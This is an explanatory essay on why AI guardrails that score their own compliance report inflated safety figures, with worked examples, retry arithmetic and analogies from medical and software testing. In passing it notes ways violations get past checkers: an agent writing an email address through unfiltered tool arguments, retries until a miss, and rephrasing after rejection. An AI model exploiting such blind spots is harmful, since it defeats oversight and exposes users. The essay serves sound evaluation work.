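# How to evaluate an AI guardrail that scores its own success

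## Output guardrails and the problem of knowing a correct answer

An output guardrail is software that checks what an AI system is about to say or do and blocks, edits or regenerates whatever breaks its rules. Operators use one to stop a language model from, for example, disclosing a customer's email address, helping someone build a biological weapon or ordering goods from an unapproved supplier.

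The operator's *policy* is the written statement, meant for people, of what the system must not produce. The *checker* is the component that decides whether an output breaks the *rules*, which are the policy as the checker applies it. The rules may be narrower or wider than the policy, or differ from it in other ways. Much of the difficulty in evaluating a guardrail comes from these differences.

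### From draft to release

The model first drafts a response to a prompt. The checker then reads the draft, and in some systems the prompt too, and returns a verdict. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) models this step as a function F(u, w), where u is the prompt and w is the draft. The checker blocks the draft if F = 1 and passes it if F = 0.

A draft that passes goes to the user, but products differ in how they handle one that fails. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* documents a set-up of its NeMo Guardrails toolkit that replaces a blocked draft with a stock refusal. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a guardrail service that can also edit the draft. Its *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a filter for personally identifiable information (PII) that can replace an email address with the tag {EMAIL} and let the rest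 of the response through. When safeguards at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, block a request to Claude Fable 5, the system can re-run that request on a less capable Opus model in the same conversation. For agents, meaning AI systems that use tools and take actions, *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) adds the options of delaying the action and escalating it to a person.

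A checker can only evaluate the content it receives. The AWS filter checks text but not the arguments that a model passes to a tool. An agent could therefore use a tool to save a customer's email address in a file without the filter masking it, and there would be no verdict to count.

### What the checker is made of

The simplest checker is a pattern list. The word filters described in AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* block listed words and phrases by exact match. Regular expressions, a notation for patterns of characters, extend the idea to text such as serial numbers. A sample rule in AWS's documentation detects email addresses by looking for a run of permitted characters, an "@", another run, a dot and at least two letters. It will find any address in the usual form but miss "mary at example dot com", which discloses the address just as well.

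Programmed rules test a condition on what the system is doing. In *AgentSpec*, which *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) lists among current enforcement systems, developers write each rule as a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement. Koch's example of an agent that buys supplies for a company fits that form. The trigger is a purchase, the predicate is that the amount exceeds EUR 5,000, and the enforcement is to wait for human approval. Such rules work well when they are clear-cut and the relevant facts are available before the action. Koch considers another requirement for the same agent, that its supplier ranking stay fair and contestable, poorly suited to this kind of rule.

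When nobody can write the condition as code, developers often train a classifier, a smaller model that learns the distinction from examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised one such classifier. Staff rewrote its "constitution", the rules that separate safeguarded content from allowed content, and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then developed new training data from the constitution, retrained the classifier and verified that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. Developers thus turn the rules into examples and the examples into a trained model, and either step can shift the boundary between safeguarded and allowed content.

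The last kind is a general language model with a prompt that asks for a verdict. The short version in NVIDIA's documentation shows the model the draft and asks for a yes or no answer on whether it is "illegal, unethical, or harmful to any person". A longer version lists conditions the draft must meet, such as containing no explicit content, abusive language or personal information. NVIDIA offers both only as starting points, and notes that the short version relies on the model's understanding of words like "ethical".

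Products often combine these kinds of guardrail. *guardscope* (2026) describes LlamaFirewall, a security framework, as combining a jailbreak detector, a check on whether an agent is still pursuing its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code. An evaluator given an accuracy figure for "the guardrail" should therefore ask which component it refers to.

### Defining, enforcing and scoring

Somebody or something has to define what counts as a violation, enforce that definition on live outputs, and score how well the system complies. A single checker can end up doing all three. In the AWS email rule, one record holds both the pattern that defines a violation and the instruction to mask whatever matches. If the operator then counts the matches, treats every other output as clean, and reports the result to a customer, the operator is also using the pattern to score compliance. The customer receives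 a *self-scored rate*, a compliance or violation rate computed with the checker that also enforces the rules.

Koch distinguishes between a governance objective, which is the normative goal; a runtime guardrail, which is a mechanism that intervenes during execution; and assurance evidence, which demonstrates which controls exist, whether they ran and what effect they had. A log of the checker's verdicts is decent evidence that the checker ran, but it doesn't show whether those verdicts matched the objective.

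Teams have understandable reasons for using the same checker to enforce the rules and measure compliance. It already runs on every output, so they can count its verdicts immediately at no extra cost, while human reviewers are slow and expensive. Using one model everywhere also simplifies the engineering. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compares four designs for a production guardrail. The developers chose one prompted language model to check both inputs and outputs because it offered the best balance of speed, ease of deployment and performance across different agents, and because a shared model interprets the boundary consistently. The same reasoning makes it natural to use that model for the monthly compliance figure too. But a consistent checker also repeats its mistakes, so agreement between enforcement and score is no evidence that either is right.

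Guardrails are often left to score themselves mainly because outputs in live use have no labels showing whether they broke the policy. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, admits giving in to this pressure. For a benchmark of code quality, senior engineers scored 15 code directories. Wahi's team tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, then let it label the other 39. Wahi writes that the alternative was to have no benchmark at all. The same paper argues that a judge which both grades and defines correctness cannot be checked against anything. I read this as an argument against giving a language model the final word on its own accuracy, not against using one as a judge, since Wahi calls language models the only scalable option for judging meaning.

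A looser form of this overlap appears throughout the research literature. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* points out that *AgentSpec* and three similar systems each came with their own benchmark. The people who designed the enforcement therefore also chose how to measure it.

### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty long before language models existed. To test a program, a tester gives it an input and checks whether the output is correct. The means of checking is called a *test oracle*, a term that dates from 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of research up to 2012, treats an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects an observed behaviour. It compares real oracles with an ideal one, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer but which nobody can know except in trivial cases.

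Some programs have no workable oracle. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called them "non-testable" and had in mind programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Patel and Hierons, in *A Mapping Study on Testing Non-testable Systems*, note that researchers use "non-testable" and "oracle problem" interchangeably for any situation in which applying an oracle is infeasible. A guardrail usually fits this broader description because of the number of drafts it checks. A careful person can often judge one draft against the policy, but people could not judge every draft the system writes in a day, which is why the operator built the checker.

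Barr and colleagues sort the ways of obtaining an oracle into four groups:

- A *specified* oracle judges behaviour against an explicit specification. This group includes assertions, conditions that a programmer places in the code and that the machine tests as the program runs.
- A *derived* oracle takes its information from something else that exists, such as the documentation, an earlier version, or a second program written independently to do the same task. Metamorphic testing, which compares verdicts on related inputs, also belongs here.
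- An *implicit* oracle relies on general knowledge of what is nearly always wrong, such as a crash. For a guardrail this would be a checker that returns nothing at all. It needs no knowledge of the policy and reveals nothing about whether a verdict was right.
- A *human* oracle is a person who looks at the result and decides. Testers fall back on this when the other kinds are missing or inadequate, and the research on it is mostly about reducing the effort.

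A guardrail's checker is commonly and usefully applied to the language model's drafts. In that role it resembles a set of assertions, a partial specified oracle that is as good as its rules. Using the checker to test the guardrail itself is a problem, because its verdict is then both the result being tested and the standard for testing it.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies of oracles that involve language models and classifies the oracles by their source of authority, meaning what one would cite to defend a verdict. An *implementation-derived* oracle takes the existing code, or the tests already written for it, as the authority. It therefore accepts whatever the code currently does, and can catch later changes but not existing faults. A self-grading checker is an oracle of this kind. Its score has some use as an alarm, since a sudden jump in the share of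 blocked drafts means that the model, the users or the checker has changed, but it cannot reveal a kind of violation that the checker has never recognised.

Calling the checker an "LLM judge" does not change this. Mughal and Bilal insist that the term describes how an answer is checked, not what gives the verdict authority. A judge may rely on a written specification, criteria supplied by a person, or only what the model learned in training. NVIDIA's longer prompt at least states some conditions that a reader can inspect, while the short one leaves nearly everything to the model.

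A guardrail that scores its own success lacks an independent check. Barr and colleagues' formal definition of checking one program against another requires two different, independently produced versions. Even then, the method can still fail because of what Patel and Hierons call *correlated failures*, in which both versions contain a fault that leads to the same wrong output, so comparing them reveals no error. Comparing a checker with itself is the extreme case, where every failure is correlated. Differential testing, which compares several checkers, is useful only to the extent that their faults differ.

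### Ten thousand drafts

In a made-up example, a model writes 10,000 drafts, of which 200 break the policy. The checker catches 150 of those 200 and wrongly blocks 98 of the 9,800 that follow the policy. To keep the arithmetic simple, the guardrail withholds blocked drafts and does not regenerate them.

| | Checker blocks | Checker passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft breaks the policy | 150 | 50 | 200 |
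| Draft respects the policy | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 248 | 9,752 | 10,000 |

The 50 drafts at the top of the middle column are *missed violations*, or false negatives: they break the policy and the checker passes them. The 98 are *wrongful blocks*, or false positives. They amount to 1% of the compliant drafts. The usual measures follow from these counts:

- *Recall* is the share of true violations that the checker catches, 150 / 200 = 75%.
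- *Precision* is the share of blocked drafts that really were violations, 150 / 248, or about 60%.
- The *remaining violation rate* is the share of released outputs that break the policy, 50 / 9,752, or about 0.51%.

A checker's error rate depends on the denominator. This checker misses a quarter of all violations, but only about one released output in 195 breaks the policy, because violations were rare to begin with. Accuracy is misleading here. The checker gives the right verdict on 9,852 drafts, or 98.5%, but a checker that blocked nothing would still score 98%.

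Recall is easy to raise if wrongful blocks do not matter. A checker that blocks everything has perfect recall and 9,800 wrongful blocks. Anthropic deliberately made a milder version of this trade when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting many false positives because misuse could be catastrophic. Its August 2026 update cut biology-related "fallbacks" to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. That figure measures the change in how often the classifier fires, so it corresponds to the 248 in the table, not the 98 or the 150.

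For some policies, no checker can avoid both kinds of error. Amer and colleagues prove that, if a model can produce any finite string, an error-free checker exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every string whether the policy forbids it. One direction of the proof is short, because an error-free checker would itself be such an algorithm. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but a policy that forbids programs according to what they would do when run is undecidable in its general form, and every checker for it gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings. A checker for such a policy may still be very good, because the theorem sets no minimum for the average error in practice. Amer and colleagues conclude that a rule against outputs with a certain meaning or effect is better written as a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern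 of use and a stated adversary. In the example, an operator could keep a promise to hold the remaining violation rate below 1%.

But the operator would have no way of knowing this. The checker's log contains only the bottom row of the table, 248 blocked and 9,752 passed, and the checker classified all 9,752 as non-violations. To split those totals into the rows above, an evaluator needs *reference labels*, which are verdicts on the drafts obtained independently of the checker.

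## How a shared checker inflates the safety score

In the example of 10,000 drafts, the checker blocked 248, so an operator who trusts it will report that 2.48% of the model's drafts broke the rules. The operator then runs the same checker on the 9,752 outputs that reached users. It flags none of them, because it has already passed every one, so the dashboard shows the violation rate falling from 2.48% to 0%. With reference labels, the dashboard would show a fall from 2.00% to 0.51%. The guardrail usefully cut the violation rate by about three quarters, but the dashboard omits the remaining violations, which reached users.

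### Where the zero comes from

Three rates determine the result. Let p be the share of drafts that break the policy, b the checker's miss rate (1 minus recall), and a its wrongful-block rate (the share of compliant drafts it stops). Of all drafts, a share pb are violations that get through, and a share (1 − p)(1 − a) are compliant drafts that get through. Users receive nothing else, so:

remaining violation rate = pb / (pb + (1 − p)(1 − a))

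In the example, pb is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 and the other term is 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, so the remaining violation rate is 0.005 / 0.9752, or 0.51%. When violations and wrongful blocks are both rare, the denominator is close to 1 and this rate is roughly pb.

The self-scored rate on released outputs does not depend on b. It is 0% whether the checker misses 5% of violations or 95%. If the checker is a prompted language model, it may give different verdicts on the same text, so a second scan may flag a few outputs. The resulting nonzero rate mostly reflects how unstable the checker is on borderline text, and violations that it misses every time still go uncounted.

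The self-scored rate on drafts, before any blocking, does depend on b. It equals p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, so it falls as the checker misses more violations, which makes the drafts look safer. The table applies four checkers to the same 10,000 drafts, of which 200 break the policy.

| Checker | Violations caught | Compliant drafts blocked | Self-scored rate on drafts | Self-scored rate on released outputs | True rate on released outputs |
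|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 5% | 190 | 98 | 2.88% | 0% | 0.10% |
| Misses 25% | 150 | 98 | 2.48% | 0% | 0.51% |
| Misses 90% | 20 | 98 | 1.18% | 0% | 1.82% |
| Blocks nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 2.00% |

The model is equally unsafe in every row, but the worse its checker is, the safer it appears. A customer comparing vendors on these two self-scored columns would prefer the guardrail that does nothing.

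Better analysis of the log can't fix this, because the log provides one number and the formula has three unknowns. A count of 248 blocked drafts is consistent with the example, but also with a model that wrote 248 violations, all of them caught, leaving a violation rate of zero. It is also consistent with a model that wrote 1,000 violations, of which the checker caught 248 and missed 752, so that 7.7% of released outputs break the policy.

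Wrongful blocks also raise the true violation rate. If the checker blocked half of all compliant drafts, users would still receive 50 violations, but among 4,950 outputs instead of 9,752, so the rate would roughly double to 1.01%. An evaluator should therefore ask for the number of violations delivered as well as the rate.

### What retries add

So far the guardrail has simply withheld blocked drafts. Many guardrails ask the model for another draft instead, and keep asking until one passes.

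If every prompt carried the same 2% risk, retrying would barely change the number of violations users receive. Each draft that passes would have a 0.51% chance of being a violation, however many drafts came before it. Users would receive about 51 violations instead of 50, because the 248 prompts that got no answer without retries would now get one.

But prompts do not all carry the same risk. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 prompts always yield violations, perhaps because they ask directly for something the policy forbids and the model always complies. The other 9,900 yield a violation 1.01% of the time. First drafts still contain 200 violations, so the log of first drafts looks the same as before. With plain blocking, the checker misses a quarter of the violations, 25 from each group, so users receive 50.

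The 100 difficult prompts never produce a compliant draft, even with unlimited retries. The checker rejects three out of four of their drafts, and the guardrail retries until the checker misses a violation, which takes four drafts on average. All 100 prompts therefore end in a violation. The other 9,900 contribute about 25 more, so users receive about 125 violations, or 1.25% of all outputs. The self-scored violation rate is still 0%, and the product no longer refuses anyone, so the dashboard shows an improvement.

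Even with a better checker, unlimited retries would deliver more violations than plain blocking. If the checker missed only 1% of violations, plain blocking would deliver 2 and unlimited retries would deliver about 101, because a violation would still get past the checker on each difficult prompt after about 100 drafts.

A limit on retries helps a great deal. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for a system that draws N candidate answers and submits one that an imperfect checker has accepted. Iyengar uses it for the chance of submitting a correct answer, but it works equally well for violations. For a prompt with violation rate p, let s be the chance that any one draft passes, which is the denominator of the earlier formula. The chance of delivering a violation within N drafts is then:

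(pb / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of passing drafts that are violations, and the second is the chance that at least one draft passes. Applied to the two groups of prompts, the formula gives these totals:

| Drafts allowed per prompt | Violations delivered | Prompts left unanswered | Remaining violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 248 | 0.51% |
| 2 | 69 | 59 | 0.70% |
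| 3 | 83 | 42 | 0.84% |
| 5 | 102 | 24 | 1.02% |
| 10 | 120 | 6 | 1.20% |
| No limit | 125 | 0 | 1.25% |

The first retry is a reasonable trade-off, with 189 more prompts answered and 19 more violations. After the third draft, nearly every additional answer contains a violation. An operator who refuses after two or three drafts therefore loses almost no legitimate answers.

These numbers assume that drafts for the same prompt are independent and that the checker's error rates are the same for every prompt and draft. If the model repeats itself word for word on a difficult prompt, a deterministic checker will repeat its verdict too. It passes 25 of the 100 difficult prompts at the first attempt and never passes the other 75, and users receive about 50 violations however often the guardrail retries. In this example, users of real systems should receive between 50 and 125 violations, depending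 on how much the wording varies between drafts. Telling the model why the guardrail rejected a draft also changes the odds, because the explanation may lead the model to comply or to rephrase the same violation in a way the checker misses.

Iyengar's data suggest that difficulty is concentrated in certain prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Checkers' errors are also concentrated in certain cases. On a related set of problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A checker with a 25% miss rate can therefore catch some violations nearly every time and miss others nearly every time.

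*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on producing training data for mathematical reasoning, reports that the chance that an accepted solution is wrong depends on the model's ability on that problem and the checker's defect rate, and does not formally depend on the number of samples. But it also reports that heavy sampling lets more solutions to the hardest problems survive, and those are the most likely to be wrong.

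The clearest experimental evidence comes from programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let language models retry tasks from HumanEval, a coding benchmark, until a solution passed the benchmark's own unit tests, which are short automatic checks on what a program returns. They then ran the accepted solutions against HumanEval+, a much larger set of hidden tests for the same tasks. A solution that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones corresponds to a violation the guardrail missed. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. An accepted solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

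The share of wrong solutions among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues note that this happened even though each attempt is independent of the ones before. It happened because models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the later attempts all go to hard ones, where an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong. The 100 difficult prompts in the example above correspond to these hard tasks.

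The experiment also gave each correct solution 1 point, subtracted between 0 and 8 points for each wrong one that got through, and gave nothing for a task with no accepted solution. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted, even with no penalty for computing time. At a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. The error rate climbed steeply with more attempts for some models and gradually for others, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. They tested only coding tasks, so an operator should not copy the limit of five. An operator can still use the method, which is to decide how many unanswered prompts are as bad as one delivered violation and set the limit from that.

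Stroebl and colleagues point out that these gaps "would have been invisible" if they had used the original tests both to select solutions and to score them, because every accepted solution would have counted as correct.

### One judge in two roles

Search researchers sometimes have the human labels that guardrail operators lack. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels to measure what happens when one automatic judge both improves a system and grades it.

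Dietz and colleagues used entries to TREC RAG 2024, part of a long-running series of shared evaluations of search systems. Human assessors had graded the relevance of the entries' results, and so had Umbrela, an open-source tool that prompts a language model for relevance grades. The researchers took the top 60 of 75 systems and reordered each one's results by Umbrela's grades, keeping the original order for ties. They then scored the reordered results with NDCG, once using the human grades and once using Umbrela's. NDCG runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant results are near the top of the list.

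Reordering made the systems better, as measured by the human labels. Dietz and colleagues treat this as a valid finding and encourage developers to adopt the technique. This improvement corresponds to the fall from 2.00% to 0.51% in the guardrail example, which people can confirm.

Twelve reordered systems scored above 0.95 by Umbrela's own scoring, which would leave almost nothing to improve. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human labels.

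The reordering also made Umbrela less reliable for comparing systems. Umbrela's scores and the human labels disagreed about which of two systems was better for about 8% of pairs before the reordering and 18% after it. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, fell from 0.84 to 0.63. It was only 0.44 among the top 20 systems, which a researcher claiming a new record has to beat. Umbrela ranked systems fairly well when they did not use it and poorly when they did, although neither the tool nor its grades had changed. One of the original entries already had a language-model evaluator built in, and it scored 0.81 by Umbrela and 0.63 by the human labels.

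A checker's accuracy on unguarded drafts does not carry over to the outputs it has selected. The checker in the example agrees with people on 98.5% of labelled drafts. That result is sound, but it does not justify using the same checker to grade what the guardrail releases. The guardrail releases only outputs that the checker passed, so every violation among them is one the checker missed.

The size of the gap in the search experiment does not predict the size of the gap for a guardrail. Umbrela sorts results by grade, whereas a guardrail makes a yes-or-no decision, and relevant search results are common while violations are usually rare. A difference between 0.95 and 0.70 in NDCG does not measure how many violations a guardrail lets through. The search experiment also had no users trying to fool the judge.

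Reordering cannot supply a relevant passage that the search system never found, so even circular scores could differ between systems and preserve some of their ranking. Guardrails that score their own released outputs all tie at 0%, so their scores cannot rank them at all. This is closer to an example from Dietz and colleagues, which they say nobody would accept as an evaluation. If the first ten results from BM25, a standard keyword-based ranking method, defined what was relevant, BM25 would achieve perfect precision on its first ten results.

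### When a test helps decide the diagnosis

Medical researchers call this kind of error *incorporation bias*. They measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing who has the disease. The bias arises when the test is part of that standard. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that it inflates both sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and specificity, the share of healthy people the test correctly clears.

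A review of research on police drug testing gives the hypothetical example of a study that tests whether a hand x-ray can predict which finger fractures will need surgery, using surgeons' decisions to operate as the reference standard. The surgeons looked at the x-rays when they decided, so the x-ray is partly being tested against itself. The review, *Methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, found a more complete overlap in all three studies it examined. Each used a field sobriety test both as the test under study and as the reference for whether a person was impaired, which is very close to what a self-scoring guardrail does.

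Doctors sometimes have no independent standard for checking a test. Pavlou and colleagues discuss a study of scans for detecting malfunctions in shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from around the brain. The researchers compared the scan results with neurosurgeons' decisions to revise the shunt, which the neurosurgeons made after viewing the scans. Pavlou and colleagues consider this reasonable because there was no independent standard, and the researchers acknowledged that they might have overestimated sensitivity. The same approach is harder to justify for a guardrail, since a person can usually read an output and compare it with the policy.

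Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) tried to measure how much difference the bias makes. Using 31 meta-analyses covering 487 studies of diagnostic tests, they compared studies that had a given design flaw with studies that did not. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. For the checker in the example, the odds of a block are 3 to 1 among violations and 1 to 99 among compliant drafts, so the ratio is 297.

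Studies with incorporation had odds ratios 1.4 times as high as studies without it. Inflation of that size would raise the example's odds ratio from 297 to about 416. But only 24 of the 487 studies had the flaw, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8, so the data are also consistent with no inflation. Rutjes and colleagues caution that the lack of a clear association does not mean evaluators can ignore a design feature in a particular study. A guardrail evaluator can learn little from the estimate about the size of the inflation, because in many of the medical examples the test was one of several things that informed the diagnosis. When a checker supplies the whole reference standard, it has no misses and no wrongful blocks by definition, and its odds ratio is infinite.

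A test can also look more accurate than it is when the reference standard tends to make the same mistakes. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a new test detects 80% of true infections and the reference test detects only 50%. Of 100 infected people, the reference identifies 50. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, the new test detects 40 of those 50, and its measured sensitivity is a correct 80%. If their results among infected people have a correlation of 0.4, it detects 48 of the 50, and its measured sensitivity is 96%. This figure is too high because the two tests find the same easy cases and the calculation leaves out the infections that the reference misses.

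Dentistry has an example of this. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation at the root of a tooth. In 34 of them, the reference label either came from a person reading the same image as the AI or had an unclear source. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% when the reference was people reading the same x-ray, but 47.9% when it was a separate three-dimensional scan read by people who did not know the product's results. A flat x-ray does not show many of these lesions, so the human reader and the AI both miss them and agree that the tooth is healthy.

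The same thing can happen with human reviewers if they see only what the checker saw. If the checker reads an agent's messages but not the arguments it passes to its tools, reviewers who read only the messages will also miss an email address that the agent writes to a file.

Statistics cannot correct the inflated score afterwards. The guardrail log has the same defect as the studies in *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, a review of tongue examination as a way of classifying strokes in traditional Chinese medicine. In those studies, the appearance of the tongue was, or may have been, part of the definition of the diagnosis. The review concludes that accuracy may be inflated to an unknown degree, and that no adjustment in the meta-analysis can restore the missing independence.

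### What a self-scored rate is good for

None of this makes the self-scored rate useless. It answers several narrower questions well, and it does so cheaply.

Rescanning released outputs with the guardrail's own checker can show whether enforcement ran everywhere it should have. The rescan should flag 0% of them, so any other result needs an explanation. Some outputs may have bypassed the checker, someone may have changed the checker since the release, or the checker may give different verdicts on the same output. The rescan is most informative when it covers places the guardrail did not check. For example, running the guardrail's email pattern over files an agent has written would find addresses that went through unmasked in tool calls. The rescan will still miss any violation the checker cannot recognize.

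Self-scored rates can also help catch regressions, meaning changes that make a system worse. The operator keeps the checker and a set of test prompts fixed, changes the model, and compares the self-scored rates on drafts before any blocking. If the checker's error rates stay the same and the model's true violation rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the self-scored rate rises from 2.48% to 3.96%. The increase is clear even though both self-scored rates are inaccurate.

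A level self-scored rate is much weaker evidence than a jump. Suppose the new model writes the same 200 violations as before, plus 200 of a kind that the checker always misses. The checker now blocks 246 drafts, and the self-scored rate falls from 2.48% to 2.46%, while the remaining violation rate rises from 0.51% to about 2.56%. An operator can reject a new model because the self-scored rate jumped, but should not approve one because the rate stayed level.

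Dietz and colleagues describe how the design company Canva uses automatic evaluation in roughly this way. Canva tests changes to its search system on synthetic documents and queries generated by a language model, discards the bad changes before any people are involved, and then tests the rest in experiments with users. The search system contained no language model at the time, which removed one way the evaluator could have favoured its own kind of output. The first stage only has to agree with the later human tests on whether a change helps or hurts. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) similarly recommends using language-model judges mainly for screening and regression testing, not for final certification in high-stakes decisions, and rechecking them against human labels whenever the provider updates the model.

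Scoring against the existing checker also makes sense when the aim is to reproduce it. Dietz and colleagues object to the BM25 example but make one exception, for work on making a search system more efficient. An operator replacing a slow checker with a faster one has a similar reason to count how often the two agree. The result shows whether the replacement preserves the old behaviour, including the old mistakes.

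The strongest case is a rule that is itself the requirement. If a contract says that every output must be a file that a particular parser accepts, then any file the parser accepts meets the requirement. The miss rate is zero by definition, so a 0% on the dashboard is accurate. Retrying is also safe, because wrongly rejecting a file only means another attempt. Stroebl and colleagues put proof checkers, programs that verify each step of a formal mathematical proof, in this category. A proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct, so a system can keep generating candidates until one passes without accepting a false one.

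The guarantee covers only the rule as written. A parser can confirm that a file is well formed, but not that its figures are right. Similarly, an operator who promises that no text matching a certain email pattern will leave the system can honestly report full compliance by counting the pattern's matches. That count doesn't support a promise that the system will not disclose customers' email addresses, because "mary at example dot com" discloses an address without matching the pattern.

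## Finding out what a reported safety figure was measured against

Published safety figures are rarely labelled as self-scored. The vendor of the guardrail in the earlier example could truthfully advertise that 99.5% of its released outputs follow the policy, which requires reference labels to measure. The vendor could also advertise 100%, which requires only a rescan with the guardrail's own checker. A customer comparing the two numbers would pick the 100%. To tell which figure is self-scored, an evaluator has to find out which people, rules and software produced each one.

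### Tracing a figure

Most of the tracing needs only the publisher's documents and a few direct questions.

1. Write the figure as a fraction. "99% safe" could refer to drafts, released outputs, blocked drafts or test cases. Ask what the publisher left out of the denominator, such as tool calls or cases where the checker returned an error, and whether the checker ran on everything that remained.
2. Find out who wrote the policy, the rules and the test cases. If someone wrote the test cases by going through the rules, the test covers only what the rules cover.
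3. Find out what produced the reference labels. It may have been a person reading the policy, a person applying the checker's own rule list, another language model, or the checker. Ask also what the comparison with those labels measured. Mughal and Bilal found that evaluations of language-model oracles usually check how closely the oracle resembles a known one, and rarely whether it catches faults.
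4. Put the events in order. A test set stops being independent of the rules once developers have changed the rules in response to it, even if a stranger wrote it.
5. List the components of the guardrail, then the components of the measurement, including models, training data and authors. Anything on both lists can cause an error that the measurement will not show.
6. Write down the strongest claim that the answers support. Where the publisher gives no answer, assume that the component is shared.

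A hypothetical vendor reports that 99.9% of responses contained no customer email address. The vendor counted only text responses and left out tool calls. Its engineers wrote the pattern for email addresses, and the same pattern produced the labels. The figure therefore supports only the claim that 0.1% of text responses matched the pattern.

### Degrees of sharing

Few measurements are free of every shared component. The table ranks the kinds of sharing by how much they hide, from most to least.

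| Shared by guardrail and measurement | What the measurement can still reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | Outputs that bypassed the checker, and unstable verdicts | Every violation that the checker consistently misses |
| The same rules, in a different program | Programming faults | Violations that the rules do not cover |
| The same model, with different instructions | Gaps in the checker's instructions | Violations that the model fails to recognise however it is prompted |
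| The same model family or training data | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that both models learned from a common source |
| The same author, with different tools | Errors in one of the tools | Cases that the author never thought of |

It is easy to overlook that a second program shares the checker's rules, because the program itself is separate. In the earlier example, 50 violations got past the checker. Suppose 40 did because no rule covers them and 10 because of programming faults. A second program that applies the same rules without the faults would find only those 10 and report a remaining violation rate of 0.10%, when the true rate is 0.51%. In one respect this is worse than the self-scored 0%, because a small nonzero figure from a separate program looks like an independent measurement. Human reviewers can miss the same 40 violations if the operator gives them the checker's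 rule list instead of the policy.

The evidence on models from one family is thinner. Yin cites Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) as showing that checking by a model from the same family brings almost no gain. An evaluator can measure how much two particular models' errors overlap by comparing several checkers on the same outputs.

The order of the table is also rough. Two programs that both enforce a EUR 5,000 spending limit share their rule completely, but this does little harm because the rule is nearly identical to the policy. If the policy is that an agent's supplier ranking must be fair, sharing the rules would leave most of the policy untested.

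### Who runs the test

Engineers who build critical software have a long-standing vocabulary for the people side of this problem. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) defines independent verification and validation as checking by an organisation that is "technically, managerially, and financially independent" of the developer. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, written about the Space Shuttle's software, explains the three terms:

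- Technical independence means that the testers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test tools. Where they have to share a tool with the developers, they should test that tool separately, in case it masks errors.
- Managerial independence means that the testers decide which parts to examine, how, and when, and which problems to pursue.
- Financial independence means that the developer does not control the testers' budget.

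An organisation can have one kind of independence without another. At the time of that study, a quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director. But it was not financially independent, since the programme funded part of its work.

The engineers' association IEEE (2005) grades five common arrangements on three kinds of independence in its verification standard, IEEE 1012. The "classical" arrangement, with an outside team and an outside budget, gets the top grade of "rigorous" on all three. An "internal" team within the developer's company gets "conditional" on all three. IEEE's reason is that such a team may overlook an error by using the same assumptions or development environment that hid it from the developers. An "embedded" team, which works alongside the developers and mainly confirms that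 they follow procedure, gets "minimal" on all three. These grades come from the standard's 2004 edition, and the current revision is IEEE (2025).

Technical, managerial and financial independence protect against different problems when evaluating a guardrail. An outside auditor may have full managerial and financial independence, but will still report 0% violations if they run the vendor's own checker over outputs it has already approved. A vendor's in-house team can find missed violations by labeling outputs against the policy, but its managers can choose a flattering sample or leave the result out of the brochure. Because an inflated score is primarily a failure of technical independence, an evaluator should check how the outputs were labeled before asking who paid for the evaluation.

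The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that independent checking found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but that findings arrived later the further the testers were from the developers. An operator who needs to know today whether a rule change broke something will want a team close to the developers, but may want a more distant one for a figure that customers will rely on.

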